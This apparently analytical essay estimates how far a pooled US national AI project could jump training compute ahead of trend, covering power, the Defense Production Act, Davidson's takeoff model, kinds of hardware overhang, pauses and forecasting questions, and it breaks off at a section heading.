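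A second calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho say these could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in a 100-day run. Under the formula's assumptions, the total would be only about 1.8 × 10^29, and they don't explain the difference. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between their two results. It is 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3, the largest known model when they wrote, and nearly 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4.

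Berg and Ho call this about two years ahead of schedule, since Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* had concluded that training runs of this size would probably be possible by 2030. The lead is a little shorter, at 1.5 years, when measured against the trend in training compute. If training compute grew 4.5 times a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, and the project's run would be nearly ten times as large. The two calculations behind the headline figure give leads of 1.2 and 1.8 years.

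### New money and pooled chips

The estimate combines two effects, and new money is the less important one. Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, close to the Apollo-scale sum of $244 billion. If the government only replaced that private spending, the project would add no chips to the country's total. If it spent the $244 billion on top, the amount of hardware bought would roughly double at constant prices, equal to about half a year of growth in training compute. If prices rose with demand, at a supply elasticity of 0.5, the amount would rise by only 26%, equal to less than two months of growth.

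Pooling the country's AI chips would add more. Berg and Ho estimate that putting them under one owner would multiply the compute of the largest project by 4 to 5, even if the project gave its biggest run no more than the usual share. That alone is worth about a year. The rest of the tenfold excess, a factor of about two, comes from the formula's assumption that every chip goes to one run for 100 days. During that time, nobody could use the chips to run experiments or serve customers.

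More recent data support the pooling estimate. OpenAI had 11–14% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. An American project that controlled half of the world's total would have 3.5 to 4.7 times as much as OpenAI.

But the gain from pooling shrinks as the leading company's share of compute grows. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that this share will grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, giving OpenAI 24–32% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. Taking control of half the world's chips would at most double what the leader had, and the lead would be four to six months.

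The same forecast has China keeping about 12% of the world's AI compute and moving it towards a single national effort. Based on figures for the end of 2025, pooling all of China's AI compute would have created a project with about as much compute as OpenAI. Pooling therefore adds more to the largest project in a country whose chips are spread across many companies than in one where a single developer already dominates.

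A pooled project could start quickly because the chips already exist. If sales of computing power grow 2.5 times in 2026, chipmakers will have sold about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and perhaps 33 to 42 million of those will be running. Suppose the United States took control of half of the running chips in January 2027 and used them only for one 100-day training run. At 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, the run would reach 1.1–1.4 × 10^29 FLOP by April. This is 16 to 20 times the trend for that date, or nearly two years ahead of it. The government would have to shut down most American AI services, and the project would need software that could train one model across hundreds of sites.

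### Would there be enough power?

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They start from the 10,200 watts needed by a server with eight H100s, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year.

They also appear to multiply the result by the 40% utilization rate. This is probably a mistake, because utilization measures how much of its maximum arithmetic a chip performs, and a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of power. Without this factor, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since chips don't always draw their maximum power, but it is likely to be much closer to 18.5 than to 7.4.

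The difference matters if the project puts all its chips in one place. Berg and Ho point to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which would meet their own estimate of the power needed but less than half of the corrected estimate of 18.5 gigawatts. They also suggest enlarging the sites already planned at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with electricity from other plants in the region. By their figures, this would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. With the corrected estimate, it would take about 10% or 29%, enough to noticeably affect other customers.

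Getting enough power is easier if the project uses many sites. Companies have already connected the chips they own to a power supply, so pooling those chips requires no new power stations. For this reason, Berg and Ho treat a single site as the worst case. But 27 million H100-equivalents would fill 18 data centers the size of Colossus 2, and the project would need very fast connections linking the sites.

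### Prices, Taiwan and trial runs

Berg and Ho concede that they leave out several difficulties. One is that the project's own demand would raise prices, and the higher prices would absorb most of the new money at first, as in the example of the newcomer with $200 billion.

A war over Taiwan is the event most likely to make a government start such a project, but it could also cut off the project's supply of processors from TSMC. A blockade would leave the United States with the chips it already had, plus whatever factories outside Taiwan could make. Pooling those chips would still work, but new money would buy very little. Berg and Ho note that a war might also make the government push harder.

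The third concession is that the smaller trial runs before a very large one take time even when chips are plentiful. Berg and Ho mention OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose training took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. With a trial at each tenfold step, the project would need two before the final run. If each trial took 100 days, followed by two months to study the results, the two would take about ten and a half months, more than half of the 1.5-year lead. The project could do some of this while it was still gathering chips, so the delay might be shorter.

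### Private spending has passed Apollo

Companies have begun to spend more than the government would in Berg and Ho's July 2025 calculation. The four largest hyperscalers plan capex of about $730 billion in 2026, which is three times the Apollo-scale sum, six times the Manhattan-scale one, and 2.4% of the GDP that Berg and Ho used. Not all of this is for AI, and some is going to other countries. If 45% pays for AI servers, as estimated earlier, they would receive about $330 billion, compared with the $195 billion a year for hardware in Berg and Ho's formula.

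The number of chips has also grown faster than the estimate assumed. If OpenAI's stock of chips keeps growing fourfold each year, it will reach 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, the number Berg and Ho expected an entire national project to have. At threefold growth, it would reach 15 million. On the current trend, chipmakers will have sold 137 million worldwide by then. A single company may therefore be able to complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2028 if it uses its chips for nothing else for 100 days, though a company with paying customers is unlikely to do this.

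A government would need to fund the equivalent of three Apollo programs at once to double the four companies' spending, and most of the extra money would go into higher prices at first. It could still pool chips, move its orders to the front of the queue, and speed up permits and power connections. It could also promise to buy chips for a decade, which might persuade suppliers to build factories they would otherwise consider too risky. But new factories take years to build, so this promise would cause a trend break around 2030 rather than a jump in 2027.

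### What the Defense Production Act allows

Most proposals for a national project rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), by the research staff of Congress, describes the three parts that remain:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other orders.
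- Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production.
- Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including one to set up voluntary agreements among companies, with some protection from antitrust law.

The act no longer allows the government to requisition resources for generating energy, contrary to what Berg and Ho write. The power to requisition property was in Title II, which lapsed in 1953, and Congress formally repealed it in 2009. The government would need some other legal authority to seize data centers or power stations. It might achieve much the same result by renting, since Title I covers services as well as materials. In principle, the president could require cloud companies to serve a government project before their other customers. The provision on voluntary agreements might help rival companies pool their chips.

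Title I of the Defense Production Act would be most useful for new chips. Nvidia would have to fill a priority order first, so the government would not have to outbid other buyers. The total supply would not increase, so those buyers would get fewer chips. The act covers domestic industry, so the government could not use it to order a factory in Taiwan to make more processors. Cowan, in *The Soldier's Servant*, a newsletter critical of the data center boom, notes that the China commission wanted its proposed AGI program to have a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's highest priority.

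Some evidence suggests that officials see the Defense Production Act as a way to influence AI chipmakers. In November 2026, Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relayed a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the law to press Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. One unnamed official said the government could force the company to shift more production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang without such an order.

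Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) could increase the supply of chips, but its budget has been small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The fund that pays for Title III can carry over only $750 million a year, and purchases or subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall normally require an act of Congress. The Defense Department has requested $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. The largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, critical minerals and munitions.

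The act may also expire. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended it to January 2026 and later to September. A temporary funding law that the president signed in September moved the date to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If it passes, a president could not give AI chips priority just by calling them important to national defense.

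### What governments have funded and ordered

In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would seriously consider an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027. The closest US equivalent so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI and supercomputers. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that federal commitments had passed $5 billion by July 2026 and that the Department of Energy had chosen its first 278 projects. The department added $159 million in awards in October, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

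The Genesis Mission gets much of its computing power from companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $2.4 billion in pledges, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) explains that companies contribute in the hope of winning revenue later. If all $2.4 billion were spent on chips at late-2025 prices, it would buy about 240,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Anthropic rents at Colossus 1.

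| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year, scaled to 2025 | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at Apollo's peak, scaled to 2025 | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four largest hyperscalers' planned capex, 2026 | about $730 billion | 2.4% |
| Defense Production Act request, fiscal 2027 | $30.4 billion | 0.1% |
| Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission | over $5 billion | 0.02% |
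| Companies' pledges to the Genesis Mission, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 0.01% |

National Compute, a private company, runs a small, voluntary version of pooling. It combines capacity from several cloud providers and sells it to researchers, businesses and government agencies. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* relays a Politico report that the company has 750 megawatts, aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030, and planned to give the Genesis Mission $100 million in computing credits. Its 2030 target is about a ninth of the power that 27 million H100-equivalents would need.

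Other governments' programs are also small by this standard. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly as many as xAI installed in the first phase of Colossus.

Orders about land and energy may matter more than the funding. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) speeds up federal permits for AI data centers and the power lines and substations that supply them. According to Cowan, it also directs agencies to offer federal land and look for suitable contaminated sites. In April 2026 Trump used Title III of the Defense Production Act to support natural gas pipelines, processing and storage, which could help fuel power stations for data centers. He invoked the act again in June for munitions and in July for critical minerals, but neither order was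 aimed at AI chips.

Federal orders cannot remove every obstacle, because states and towns control much of the permitting. LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says New York has stopped approving new data centers for a year, 16 other states are considering similar bans, and at least 100 local governments have passed their own. Higher electricity prices have made data centers unpopular, and some candidates who opposed them won in the November 2026 elections.

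In the same month, Trump said that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad and threatened a "huge tax" on any that did. 444's *Trump megtiltja az amerikai cégeknek, hogy külföldön építsenek adatközpontokat* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that he gave few details and that it is unclear how the government would enforce a ban. If the government did enforce one, companies would have to find sites and power at home for projects they had planned overseas, and some chips might start running later than if the government had not intervened.

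## What a jump in compute would do to takeoff speed

How much a jump in compute would speed up AI progress depends on how much the extra compute improves AI and how close AI is to doing most human work when the jump happens. Researchers have only rough estimates of either, but these are good enough to show that the timing of the jump matters a lot.

### What ten times as much compute buys

A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, an essay about sudden AI takeoff, expects that when AI matches top humans, each tenfold increase in compute will add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability, which is the gap between an average person and someone who does better than 88% of people. At that rate, if "strongly superhuman" means 3 standard deviations above the best human, an AI at the best human's level would need about 300 times as much compute to become strongly superhuman.

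Tom Davidson's 2023 study of takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, gave a much higher estimate: a tenfold increase in training compute would add about 60 IQ points, or 4 standard deviations. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. If that pattern held, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, because it also needs more data, so a tenfold increase in compute would add only half as many points. Davidson admits that this is a heroic extrapolation. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three, and neither comes from measurements of AI systems.

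Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. Davidson accounts for this by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the algorithms of 2025 need only a tenth of the compute that those of 2020 needed for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020. Efficiency doubles every one to two years in most areas where researchers have measured it. Davidson cautiously assumes a doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter for human-level AI, although he writes elsewhere that the efficiency of AI software is doubling about once a year.

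Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic progress raises the growth of effective compute to between 6-fold and 9-fold a year. A tenfold jump in physical compute would put physical compute 1.5 years ahead of its trend, but effective compute only 1.0 to 1.3 years ahead. The jump might also improve algorithms, since researchers could test more ideas at once.

Developers would need months to train a better model with the extra compute. A large training run takes about 100 days, and a run hundreds of times larger than any before it would need trial runs that might take most of a year. In the meantime, developers can use the compute to let existing models think for longer. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson suggests that 100 times as much thinking might make up for a training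 run that was ten times too small. At that rate, using ten times as much compute for inference would help about as much as making the training run three times larger.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between two milestones. At the first, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and at the second, all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything people do with their brains or could do remotely, and he weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and there is enough compute to replace everyone doing the task.

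The 20% starting point is already a very large change. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. But this milestone describes what AI could do, which may be far ahead of what people use it for. Davidson notes in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the study, that regulation and safety concerns could spread the economic effects of a fast takeoff in capabilities over many decades.

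His basic calculation is a distance divided by a speed:

**takeoff time ≈ gap in effective compute / average speed of crossing it**

The gap is the extra effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, compared with AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He relies on several weak pieces of evidence:

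- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. He guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
- The comparison with brain size suggests only one or two.
- Companies find it hard to automate part of a job without reorganizing the rest. AI that could easily take over 20% of tasks may therefore be close to taking over all of them, which makes the gap smaller.
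- Developers may be able to train AI for 20% of tasks on problems that take seconds, but need problems that take months to train it for the rest. This would make the gap more than five orders of magnitude.

To estimate takeoff speed, Davidson starts with a simple model in which AI doesn't help with its own development. Effective compute first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, while developers put a rising share of the world's chips into the largest training run. Once they can't raise that share, growth falls to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Growth averages about 0.5, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years.

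The full model adds more obstacles, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years. It then lets AI help with software and chip research and raise economic output, which shortens takeoff to five years. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions and got a median of about three years. The median is shorter partly because he rejected combinations of assumptions under which AI would already have automated a noticeable part of the economy, and most of those combinations had large gaps.

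The table shows the number of years from 20% to 100% in the main simulations, in a version that assumes human-level AI needs less compute, and in Davidson's own judgment after allowing for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Main simulations | Lower compute requirement | Davidson's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
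| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider at both ends. He thinks AI could suddenly become much more capable for reasons other than compute, but also that gathering data, deploying AI and moving people to new work could take longer than they do in the model.

Compute has grown faster since 2023 than in Davidson's model. Training compute has grown 4.5 times a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude, and an annual doubling of software efficiency adds another 0.3. At the combined rate of 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in a little over four years with no help from AI. Davidson assumed that world spending on AI compute would double every three years, or grow 1.26 times a year, after investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential. Hyperscalers' capex has recently grown faster than that, at 1.7 times a year, although it is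 unlikely to continue at this rate until 2030.

### Before, during or after

A tenfold jump in compute would cover a quarter of the gap if Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude is right. It would cover the whole gap if the gap is one order of magnitude, and an eighth of it if the gap is eight.

The time the jump saves also depends on when it happens, because progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. In Davidson's toy model, the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, so when AI can do half the tasks, progress is twice as fast as with no AI help. Automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast in his full simulations, and the toy model reproduces this effect.

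Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude, each of which lets AI do another 20% of tasks, and that effective compute would grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year without AI's help. The time left is then:

**years left = 5 × (share of tasks AI can't yet do)²**

At the start of takeoff the share is 0.8, so takeoff lasts 3.2 years. A sudden tenfold jump in compute cuts the share by 0.2, with these results:

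| When the jump arrives | Length of takeoff | Years left just before the jump | Years left just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeoff | 3.2 years, but about two years sooner | – | – |
| At the start | 1.8 years | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Halfway across the gap | 2.6 years | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One order of magnitude from the end | 3.0 years | 0.2 | 0 |

A jump at the start saves the most time, but one in the middle might be more dangerous because people who thought they had almost ten months left would have about ten weeks. A jump near the end can save only about ten weeks, which is shorter than a 100-day training run. It would therefore hardly matter unless developers used the extra chips to run more AI researchers or let their models think for longer.

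If the jump comes before takeoff, takeoff would start and end sooner but last just as long. At today's faster growth, takeoff would come about one year sooner instead of two. A lasting trend break in chip price-performance would shorten takeoff. If price-performance started to double every year instead of growing 1.39 times, effective compute would grow by an extra 0.16 orders of magnitude a year, and takeoff would last 2.4 years instead of 3.2, however early the trend break began.

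Under Davidson's definition, a jump in compute after takeoff can't change how long takeoff lasted. But it would let people run ten times as many human-level AIs and might lead sooner to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. Even without a jump, Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after human-level AI.

These numbers are sensitive to the size of the gap. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts 1.6 years without a jump and less than five months with a tenfold jump at the start. The toy model assumes all the extra compute immediately goes into the largest training run.

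### Three meanings of "overhang"

People who worry about sudden jumps often talk about a "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang". They agree that these terms mean having more hardware than AI currently uses, but they disagree about what the extra hardware would do.

Nick Bostrom used the term "overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how quickly human-level AI might become superintelligent. If hardware is plentiful when someone writes the first human-level software, the software's owners can run many copies of it or run it much faster. An overhang in this sense shortens the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. It doesn't affect how quickly AI reaches human level, so it has no direct effect on takeoff as Davidson defines it.

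AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. As soon as one system works, there could be very many. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI would be very expensive to run, so it would stay rare for a while. The definition concerns how suddenly AI would affect the world.

A hardware overhang in AI Impacts' sense could already exist. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also a common estimate for the human brain. If someone found software as efficient as the brain, the 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 could run about six million human-level AIs, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed and ignoring memory limits.

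Even without such efficient software, the chips needed to train a human-level AI could run many copies of it. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, training takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and running one copy takes 10^16 FLOP/s. A cluster that finished this training in 100 days could run about 10 trillion copies. If training takes only 10^31 FLOP, the cluster could run about 100 million copies, and at 10^28 FLOP about 100,000. A hardware overhang is therefore hard to avoid if developers reach human-level AI through very large training runs.

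AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" differently, to mean how far leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. Others say more simply that an overhang exists if developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. "Room to scale" is a clearer name for this. It could make AI capabilities jump before human-level AI exists, so it matters most for Davidson's kind of takeoff.

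Developers still have a fair amount of room to scale up their largest training runs using existing chips. In a 100-day run with 8-bit numbers, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have done about 220 times as much computing as Grok 4's training took, and OpenAI's chips alone about 23 times as much. Davidson estimated in 2023 that developers could raise the largest run's share of the world's compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that this factor would shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. A factor of 220 is roughly what one would expect partway through that decline.

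The different kinds of overhang can move in opposite directions. A developer that puts more of its chips into one training run has less room to scale up training afterwards, but it can still use those chips to run copies of the finished model. Buying more chips and using them to serve customers increases both the room to scale up training and the capacity to run copies.

### Does building more chips now make takeoff slower or faster?

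Some people argue that investing heavily now is safer because it leaves less room to scale up later. Developers would reach each level of capability sooner, but they wouldn't have a large reserve of compute when AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.

Davidson's model somewhat supports this argument. Most of his simulated takeoffs of less than a year combine a small gap with a lot of room to scale, or have AI doing much of the research before takeoff begins. In his simple model, a developer that can still raise its largest run's share of the world's chips tenfold crosses a gap of four orders of magnitude in about eight years. A developer that has already used that room needs ten years, because effective compute grows by only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. For a gap of two orders of magnitude, the time rises from two or three years to five. Takeoff also starts earlier when that room has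 already been used, so a slower takeoff doesn't mean that human-level AI arrives later.

However, the argument applies to using existing chips more fully, not to making more of them. Sam Altman's reported plan to expand chip production, for example, would have increased the supply of chips available for any later training run. If most of those chips had gone to inference, developers would have had more room to scale than before. The plan would also have provided more hardware to run copies of the first human-level AI. On this view, the limited supply of chips is one of the main things keeping takeoff slow, so people who want a slow takeoff should not rush to increase it.

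Supporters of early investment can reply that people would build the chips eventually, and that it is better to build them while AI is still weak. That is reasonable if the alternative is an equally large expansion during takeoff. But factories built early keep producing, and they don't prevent a second expansion once AI becomes more profitable. The disagreement seems to be about whether early investment replaces later investment or adds to it, and nobody has good evidence on this.

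### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has given the best-known argument that investment will keep takeoff gradual. He expects people to build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. The very powerful AI would already be worth a lot of money, so companies would compete to improve it and take the easy gains as they appeared. If using ten times as much compute would obviously pay for itself, a company would soon do it.

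Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. This would still be extremely fast by normal standards. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, none of the last five doublings of world output took less than half as long as the one before. If the compute needed for human-level AI is fixed, a slow takeoff also makes human-level AI arrive sooner, because more useful AI in earlier years speeds up research.

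Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, doesn't expect a four-year doubling to come first. A new kind of algorithm might work so much better than current ones that earlier AI would give investors little idea of what was coming, and they couldn't scale up an algorithm before anyone had thought of it. The chips that companies had already bought for other kinds of AI would then make the jump larger. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives about a one-third chance to a fast takeoff.

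Recent investment fits Christiano's argument fairly well. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips long before AI can do all cognitive tasks, and training compute has grown smoothly. But Yudkowsky's scenario only requires investors to fail to anticipate one important idea, which could happen even while they spend heavily on existing methods. That spending is therefore weak evidence against his scenario.

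### Would a pause store up a jump?

A pause in AI development could create room to scale if chips kept improving in the meantime. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid progress would follow a limit on training compute only if governments suddenly lifted the limit or someone evaded it, and if progress could then catch up with where it would otherwise have been.

In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, a commenter estimates that after a three-year pause a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. That would require price-performance to grow fourfold each year. At the measured growth rates of 39% to 49% a year, the same money would buy only about three times as much, so the commenter's figure is roughly 20 times too high.

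The jump could still be large if companies kept buying chips. Three years of normal growth at 4.5 times a year would make the largest training run about 91 times larger. The first run after a pause would fall short of this by an amount that depends on what people did in the meantime:

- If chips only became cheaper and training budgets didn't grow, the first new run would be about three times larger than the last one before the pause.
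- If the pause limited only the largest runs, companies might keep buying chips for inference. A compute stock that grew 2.5 times a year would allow a run about 16 times larger.
- If software also doubled in efficiency every year, effective compute would rise about 125-fold, or half of Davidson's best-guess gap.

A complete halt that destroyed the market for AI chips would therefore lead to a much smaller jump in compute afterward than a limit on large training runs alone. Developers would still need time for trial runs, and even after a 125-fold jump they would have less effective compute than if there had been no pause. The pause would delay powerful AI but could make the last stage of its development faster.

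*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by AI Impacts, concludes that there are no good precedents for an overhang. The search covered several hundred graphs from the group's own case studies and a database of 135 technologies. In an overhang, progress should be steady, then pause for an outside reason, then return rapidly to the old trend because an important input kept improving during the pause.

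The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly from 1963, but they didn't quite reach the old trend and progress soon stopped again. Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up completely, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a discussion of the findings, includes the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case, but the other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

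AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, they replaced the ban with strict rules. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a pause and return slowly, if at all. And when a technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, a pause reduces the money available to improve that input. AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump, although it considers a jump plausible enough to worry about.

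A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objects that AI may differ from most other technologies because its bottleneck is compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if developers pause work on the most advanced AI. Progress in most other technologies required solving problems in the technology itself, which nobody could do during a pause.

The objection is right that AI depends on compute, but chip improvements now depend heavily on demand from AI. Data centers brought in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, so a complete halt to AI would remove most of the company's reason to develop better chips. Sales of phones and computers would still fund better factories, but probably not much more high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. If the pause covered only the largest training runs, demand for inference would keep most of this development going, and the objection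 would be much stronger.

The historical search is also limited because few technologies have had a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and an input that kept improving. Finding only one partial overhang among them makes a jump after a pause seem less likely, but it is weak evidence about a technology whose main input has been growing severalfold each year.

### From revenue to more chips

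Once AI can do a large share of human work, its revenue could pay for more chips, which would lead to better AI and more revenue. Davidson's model includes this feedback, but long lead times for chips limit how much it can speed up a short takeoff.

At the 20% milestone, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. If AI developers collected a tenth of that and spent half of their share on servers, the extra $500 billion would roughly double AI server sales, which TrendForce estimates at $479 billion for 2026. With a supply elasticity of 0.5 in the first year and 3 later, the extra spending would buy 26% more servers at first and 68% more eventually. Even the larger increase equals only about seven months of growth at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year.

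New chip factories take three to five years to reach mass production, so factories that companies decide to build at the start of a three-year takeoff will add almost no compute before it ends. The compute available during takeoff will come mostly from earlier decisions, so a jump caused by revenue is more likely before takeoff, while investors are paying for future profits. But in a ten-year takeoff, AI revenue could pay for several rounds of new factories.

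AI might shorten these delays by improving chip designs, getting more out of existing factories and helping to build new ones. Davidson thinks limited equipment would still slow progress. He guesses that unlimited human-level AIs, with no additional equipment, could speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise world output only about sixfold. Better designs would then arrive much faster than the factories needed to mass-produce them.

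### Fast progress without new chips

AI progress could also accelerate without a jump in compute. If AI takes over research on algorithms, better algorithms let the same chips do more of that research, which leads to still better algorithms. Daniel Eth and Davidson developed this argument in 2025 for the research organization Forethought, and they call the result a software intelligence explosion.

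Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement provides more extra research than the next improvement requires, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows down:

**time for each doubling relative to the one before = 2^((1 − r)/r)**

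In a 2023 study, Davidson estimates that r is about 1.25, so each doubling would take about 13% less time than the one before. He expects the first doubling after human-level AI to take a month or less. If it takes a month, effective compute would rise tenfold in just under three months without any new chips. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before, and the same rise would take a little over four months. Software could therefore match a tenfold jump in chips within months even without accelerating, as long as the first doubling is that fast.

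The main objection is that AI researchers need compute for experiments. If they had to test their ideas on large models, a fixed number of chips would limit how many tests they could run, however many researchers there were. They would also have to train new models to benefit from most improvements. A tenfold improvement in algorithms lets a developer repeat an old 100-day run in ten days, but using it to build a much more capable model could still take 100 days. A tenfold rise every three months would therefore be hard to sustain.

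Davidson takes these limits seriously and still gives about a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate for a time on roughly fixed hardware. His value of r comes from what he calls a shaky estimate of research spending and from very uncertain measurements of past progress. It is close enough to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion.

If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, a sudden increase in chips during takeoff would matter even more than the toy model suggests, because it would speed up research as well as allow larger training runs. If experiments are not the bottleneck, limits on new chips would do little to slow takeoff once AI had automated its own research. The number of chips would still affect takeoff's initial speed. Ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers, but research would speed up less than tenfold because some of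 it has to happen in sequence.

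## How to turn this into a forecast

A forecast about a jump in compute is useful only if people can later agree on whether the jump happened. "Will there be an explosion in AI compute by 2028?" is a bad question because it doesn't define "explosion" or specify whose compute counts and when to count it. For example, Anthropic's own compute jumped when it rented Colossus 1, but the world's total did not change, so two people could give opposite answers. A third might count Stargate's $500 billion on the day of the announcement.

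A much better question is "Will Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, as it stands on July 1, 2028, give a median estimate of at least 56 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in December 2027?" It specifies the quantity, owner, date, threshold and data source. The explorer's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If that kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach about 28 million by the end of 2027. The threshold is twice that amount.

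The threshold has to be well above the trend because the data are uncertain. The 90% interval for OpenAI's compute in 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so revising the estimate could by itself put the company past a threshold 20% above the trend.

It also helps to compare the trend with the company's own forecast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, and its chips keep becoming more energy-efficient at the recent rate, OpenAI would have about 20 million H100-equivalents. Staying on trend would require about 40% more than that.

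### Choosing a data source

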